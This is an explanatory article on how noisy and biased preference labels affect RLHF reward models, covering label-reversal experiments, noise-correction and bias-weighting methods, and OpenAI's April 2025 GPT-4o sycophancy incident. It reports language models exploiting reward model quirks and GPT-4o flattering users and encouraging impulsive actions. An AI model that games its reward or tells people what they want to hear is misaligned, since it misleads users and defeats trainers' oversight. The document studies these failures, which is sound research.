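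Reward models can rely on surface features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that features such as length and flattery had an average correlation of 0.36 with reward models' preferences, but −0.12 with people's. The paper traced this reliance to patterns in the training data. The people in the study hadn't rated that data, so some of the gap may come from differences between them and the original raters.

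Random errors can do some of the same damage. A reward model trained on noisy data has accidental quirks, and the language model can exploit those too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a language model's reward kept rising after its score from a larger, more trusted reward model began to fall.

### What happens when researchers add errors

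The clearest way to measure the effect of random errors is to reverse some labels on purpose and then train on them. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* did this with human comparisons of chatbot replies, using two methods. The first trained a reward model and used it to choose the best of 20 replies. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-5 then compared the replies from each method with replies from the starting model. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the new replies.

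| Model and method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.2, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3, reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen 3, DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |

Even with 40 per cent of the labels reversed, only one of the four combinations did worse than the starting model. On a second task, summarising Reddit posts, all four still won more than half the time.

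The data behind the first column already contains errors. The replies came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the labels in that collection are noisy. Wu cites 63 per cent agreement between researchers and raters on the same collection. If every comparison had a right answer and both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, that agreement would mean about 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. Reversing 40 per cent of the labels at random would raise that to 45 per cent, just below the 50 per cent at which the signal disappears.

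In Wu's experiment on HH-RLHF, reversing 10 per cent of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which explains why developers may miss the damage. But the average gap between the model's scores for the better and worse answers halved when about 16 per cent of labels were reversed, or about 33 per cent for a larger model.

Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 replies. With half the labels reversed, the chosen replies were no better than random ones, but their reward model scores still rose as the number of replies to choose from increased. The noise also made the reward model rely more on length, a superficial cue. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half were reversed. Wu judged quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so any mistakes that Anthropic's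 raters shared counted as correct.

The effect of errors also depended on which pairs had them. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest difference in reward, the small reward model changed its preference on 40 per cent of pairs. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent with the largest difference, the model changed its preference on 23 per cent. Raters are more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so experiments that spread errors evenly may underestimate the harm.

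### Can training correct the labels?

Some training methods try to recognise wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each label with the preference the model has formed so far. If the two strongly conflict, it treats the label as reversed. If the model has little preference either way, it treats the pair as a tie.

*PLC-DPO* tests a method for handling noisy labels on AI-made ratings with between 5 and 30 per cent of the labels reversed. It compares each trained model with one that ordinary DPO trained on the unaltered labels, and a score of 50 per cent means the two were equally good. With 30 per cent of labels reversed, the new method scored 62 per cent, while an older one, rDPO, fell to 27 per cent. The comparison used only 80 questions, and in a separate check, scores on those questions varied by about seven points between training runs, so the large gap is more informative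 than the exact scores.

The method can detect random mistakes because they conflict with the pattern in the other labels. But a mistake that most raters share is part of that pattern, so the method could keep it and reverse the labels of the few raters who got it right, such as Nora in the earlier example. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors in the models can mislead the method.

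### Why noisy ratings still improve models

These experiments also suggest that human feedback can be useful even when it contains errors. After training on HH-RLHF with its original errors, Llama 3.2 wrote replies that another AI model rated better than the starting model's 85 per cent of the time. The judging model may favour long or confident answers, as people do, but style is unlikely to explain all of such a large improvement.

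Some models can improve even when their rewards are very inaccurate. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) studied reasoning tasks with known answers and found that models could improve on some of them even with random rewards, provided they were already good at that kind of task. Accurate rewards still produced the largest improvements in every kind of task. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. A verifier checks answers automatically, so this evidence is more about training in general than about human raters.

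An average improvement can hide a specific fault. For example, a model can write better replies to most prompts but also become more likely to agree with users who are wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This is called sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

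OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

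Before the release, some of OpenAI's in-house expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. Its existing tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company released the model because of those users' reactions and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

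The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on whether people liked an answer. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. The expert testers' judgement was more independent, but OpenAI gave it less weight because it was subjective.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, then restored the previous version of the model over about 24 hours. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase, give hands-on testing more weight, and emphasise users' long-term satisfaction more in training.

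Both accounts attribute the sycophancy to users' feedback, and neither mentions a mistake by paid raters. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight each signal had, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the change came from the thumbs data. It also hasn't explained where the main reward signal came from. If that signal was based on paid ratings, paid raters were helping to limit the sycophancy. The case is good evidence that a bias shared by many people can get through training and testing, but weak evidence of how often paid raters have that bias.

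### Tracing sycophancy to people's preferences

According to Shapira and colleagues, a 2024 study of comparison data by Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether reward models have the same tendency. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On about 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the agreeing answers got a higher average score than the correcting ones.

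Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, so the same reward model can make a chatbot more honest or more sycophantic depending on the question. Public reward models may differ from the ones large laboratories use, so the percentages don't transfer directly to ChatGPT.

Raters' preferences don't have to favour correction in most comparisons to prevent the problem. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the average reward gap depends on the logarithm of the odds in each comparison. Suppose agreement beats correction 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs of answers, but loses 99 per cent of the time in a tenth:

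(9 × ln(0.6 / 0.4) + ln(0.01 / 0.99)) / 10 ≈ −0.09

The result is negative, so on average the reward model rewards correction more than agreement. When raters nearly always reject the worst flattery, those rejections can outweigh a mild preference for agreement elsewhere, provided the reward model can represent the raters' preferences accurately.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that sycophancy will be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a separate rater is less likely to share the user's mistaken belief. Nobody has confirmed this, but it fits the GPT-4o case, in which users were rating replies to their own messages. If correct, it would be a reason for companies to have one person write the prompt and another compare the replies.

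### Giving less weight to biased choices

In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed giving each comparison a weight that depends on how rational the rater's choice probably was. They add a number called β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*a* − *b*)))

Ordinary training uses the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask an AI judge for the probability *D* that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the belief that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. They then calculate:

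β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *D*)))

Here θ is the value of *D* at which β falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. With *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a 20 per cent probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80 per cent probability gets 0.05. At the start of training, the choice more likely to be biased has about a twentieth as much influence as the other. The judge assesses the chosen answer instead of the question, so a choice that avoids the bias keeps nearly full weight even if the question misleads many raters.

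The main test used about 29,000 multiple-choice problems covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues turned each problem into a choice between the least biased answer, which they counted as correct, and the most biased. They simulated raters who often preferred the biased answer. Before this training, the model chose the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct after ordinary training | Correct after weighted training |
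|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The results for ordinary training follow the pattern of the error formula. When half the choices were biased and half were correct, the labels contained no overall preference and the model changed little. When three-quarters of the choices were biased, the simulated raters were right 25 per cent of the time, but the trained model was right less than 2 per cent of the time.

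Weighted training worked only when the AI judge could recognise the bias. It raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training for the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85 per cent of the time. For the four biases on which the judge was close to guessing, the gain was one point at most. Horter and colleagues also used problems with known answers to choose *k* and θ and to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong. Companies have few known answers for the open-ended questions on which raters most need help.

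The experiment included no human raters, and the judge has no information about how long a person spent on a comparison or whether they were tired. It infers irrationality from the choice alone, so someone has to decide in advance which choices count as biased. This is easy for a problem about coin tosses. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when an AI model overrules what people say they prefer, but argue that they apply the method only to biases that psychologists have studied for decades.

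The boundary is harder to draw in ordinary conversations, such as the earlier example of the user who failed an exam. If the AI judge treats a preference for the sympathetic reply as an emotional bias, the reward model will learn mostly from the raters who preferred the study plan, even though the raters who preferred the sympathetic reply made no mistake.
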